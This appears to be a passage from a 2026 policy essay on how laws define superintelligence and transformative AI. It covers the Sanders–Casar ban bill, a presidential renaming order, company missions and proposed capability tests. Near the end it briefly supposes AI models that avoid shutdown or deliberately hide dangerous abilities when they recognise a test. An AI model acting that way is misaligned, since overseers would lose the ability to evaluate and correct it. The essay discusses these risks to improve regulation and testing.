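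The *Los Angeles Times* article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill long odds in a Republican Congress. But Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the pause and the ban to be priorities from the first day. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill and could tighten the definition when they do. President Trump, who opposes sweeping federal oversight of AI, could veto it.

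### A president's name for all AI

On 29 September 2026, five days after Casar introduced the House bill, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text of Executive Order 14434 and describes the order as an attempt to improve the technology's image at a time when 71 per cent of Americans in one poll wanted stricter controls. A few days earlier, Croxton (2026) had noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a term of art.

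The order keeps the old legal definition under the new name. Mondaq paraphrases that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter and the chess engine Stockfish both meet it. The order justifies the change by citing the "transformative capabilities" of these technologies, so it applies the language of superintelligence and transformative AI to systems that don't qualify as either.

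The order has little immediate legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that it changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and has no penalties. It is more likely to cause confusion. When Casar presented the ban on superintelligence, he complained that Trump "wants to encourage it", but Trump was already using the term for AI in general, so the two men may have meant different things.

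The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal by early December, but Arnold & Porter notes that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, so Kratsios may have delivered it privately.

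Congress would have to enact any new definition, and a careless one could do more harm than the change of name. The order describes systems that do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". If Congress replaced the definition in existing laws with one like that, those laws might no longer cover a simple program that ranks job applicants. A definition broad enough to cover the program would not describe superintelligence.

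In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably require a cost-benefit analysis and could face a challenge on free-speech grounds. Such a rule would also make company filings less informative, because a reader who saw that a firm was investing in "super intelligence" couldn't tell whether it was buying customer-service software or trying to build a machine smarter than any human.

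Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the order. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document. The companies promise internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. According to Reuters, the companies have since agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December.

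The Accord addresses every company that trains and deploys "frontier models", whether or not anybody has built a superintelligence. Its controls concern specific dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. These duties would be the same if the Accord's title said "artificial intelligence" instead of "superintelligence".

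### What the companies say they are for

Anthropic's mission is to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. The mission concerns the outcome for the whole world, so Anthropic could fail even if all its own models were harmless, because another company's model might cause a disaster. The mission also covers harm from obedient systems, which a goal of building aligned AI could leave out. This breadth makes the mission hard to enforce, because people might argue for decades about whether the transition was over and whether it had been safe.

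Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company could fulfil this mission completely by building a safe superintelligence and keeping it sealed in a laboratory. But that system would not help the world through the transition through transformative AI described in Anthropic's mission unless somebody used what it produced.

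Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that he wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He said it would help people pursue their own goals, and contrasted it with a central system that automates all valuable work. He was describing who would control the technology more than how capable it would be. An assistant could help people pursue their goals without exceeding the best human experts at anything.

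OpenAI's official mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company was turning its aim beyond AGI to superintelligence. Its firmest promise is still about AGI. The 2018 charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with suitable values that comes close to building AGI first. Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If Astra qualifies as AGI, no rival can now build AGI before OpenAI, so the promise can no longer apply. Read literally, it doesn't cover the race to superintelligence that OpenAI now says it is in.

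OpenAI and Microsoft tried an effect-based trigger in a contract. Keep the Future Human mentions leaked documents that reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion in revenue. Other accounts said profits, which would be a very different threshold because a company that spends all its revenue makes no profit. Accountants can check either figure, whereas "human-level" has no comparable test. But sales don't show how capable or dangerous a model is. A popular but ordinary model might eventually meet the threshold, and a dangerous one that OpenAI never released would not. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, so the decision again depends on the kind of judgement that the financial threshold was supposed to replace.

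### Which triggers work in advance

| Trigger | Where it appears | When somebody could first apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | MIRI's draft treaty, both bills | Before training begins | Includes harmless models and misses efficient ones |
| Superiority to people in general | The 2025 Statement, both bills | Once a system exists to test | No agreed list of fields or human standard |
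| Power to destroy or disempower humanity | MIRI's draft treaty, Sanders and Casar's bill | Once a system exists, and only by inference | Nobody can run the full test |
| Revenue or profit | OpenAI's reported contract | After the sales | Measures demand, not danger |
| A change like the industrial revolution | Anthropic's mission | While the change is under way, or later | Too late to prevent it |

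A rule based on either superintelligence or transformative AI can apply before training begins only if it relies on a forecast or a proxy. After training, superintelligence is easier to use as a test, because an inspector can examine the finished system before its owner releases it. If transformative AI means AI that has actually caused a transformation, the term applies too late to inform that decision. Defining it as AI that "could cause" a transformation allows an earlier decision, but if a company lost its licence and sued, a judge would have to choose between two economists' growth forecasts.

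Rules about slower harms, such as lost wages, can still use effects as their trigger. A government could pass a law now that automatically raises unemployment benefits whenever workers' share of national income falls below a stated level. It wouldn't have to prove that AI caused the fall or decide what to call the systems involved.

### The case for capability tests

Legislators could leave both terms out of the operative part of a law and name particular abilities instead. Regulators would ask whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, break into a protected network, avoid being shut down, or do AI research without people. Such a law would cover a narrow system with any one of these abilities, but not a system that is brilliant at mathematics and has none of them. Maas argues that law should be based on a technology's effects on society and its dangerous capabilities, rather than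 on whether a single system has become fully general.

Sanders and Casar already include such a list in their bill. It would halt work on AI that can develop biochemical weapons or replace people in building new AI, and their proposed department would supervise the removal of other dangerous capabilities. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. This is close to the target Narayanan prefers over superintelligence.

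Capability tests also do well on legal scholar Jonas Schuett's requirements for legal definitions, which Maas reviews. Schuett says a definition should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, and cover neither too much nor too little. For example, the test "completes this intrusion into a copy of a bank's network in at least one of 100 attempts" is precise, and officials can replace the exercise when it becomes outdated.

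Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose that a model can do something dangerous in 2 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, testers have a 64 per cent chance of seeing the ability at least once in 50 attempts, and a 98 per cent chance in 200. A criminal with the same model can try thousands of times. The testers' chances would be lower if a misaligned model recognised the test, because it might hide the ability on purpose. A list of dangers to test for can also include only those that somebody has thought of.

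The tests also need a trained model, so they can't replace a limit on training, though the two can work together. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties of evaluation, but its developer can use evidence about the model's abilities to argue that it poses no such risk. This still lets companies train the model first, which MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent.
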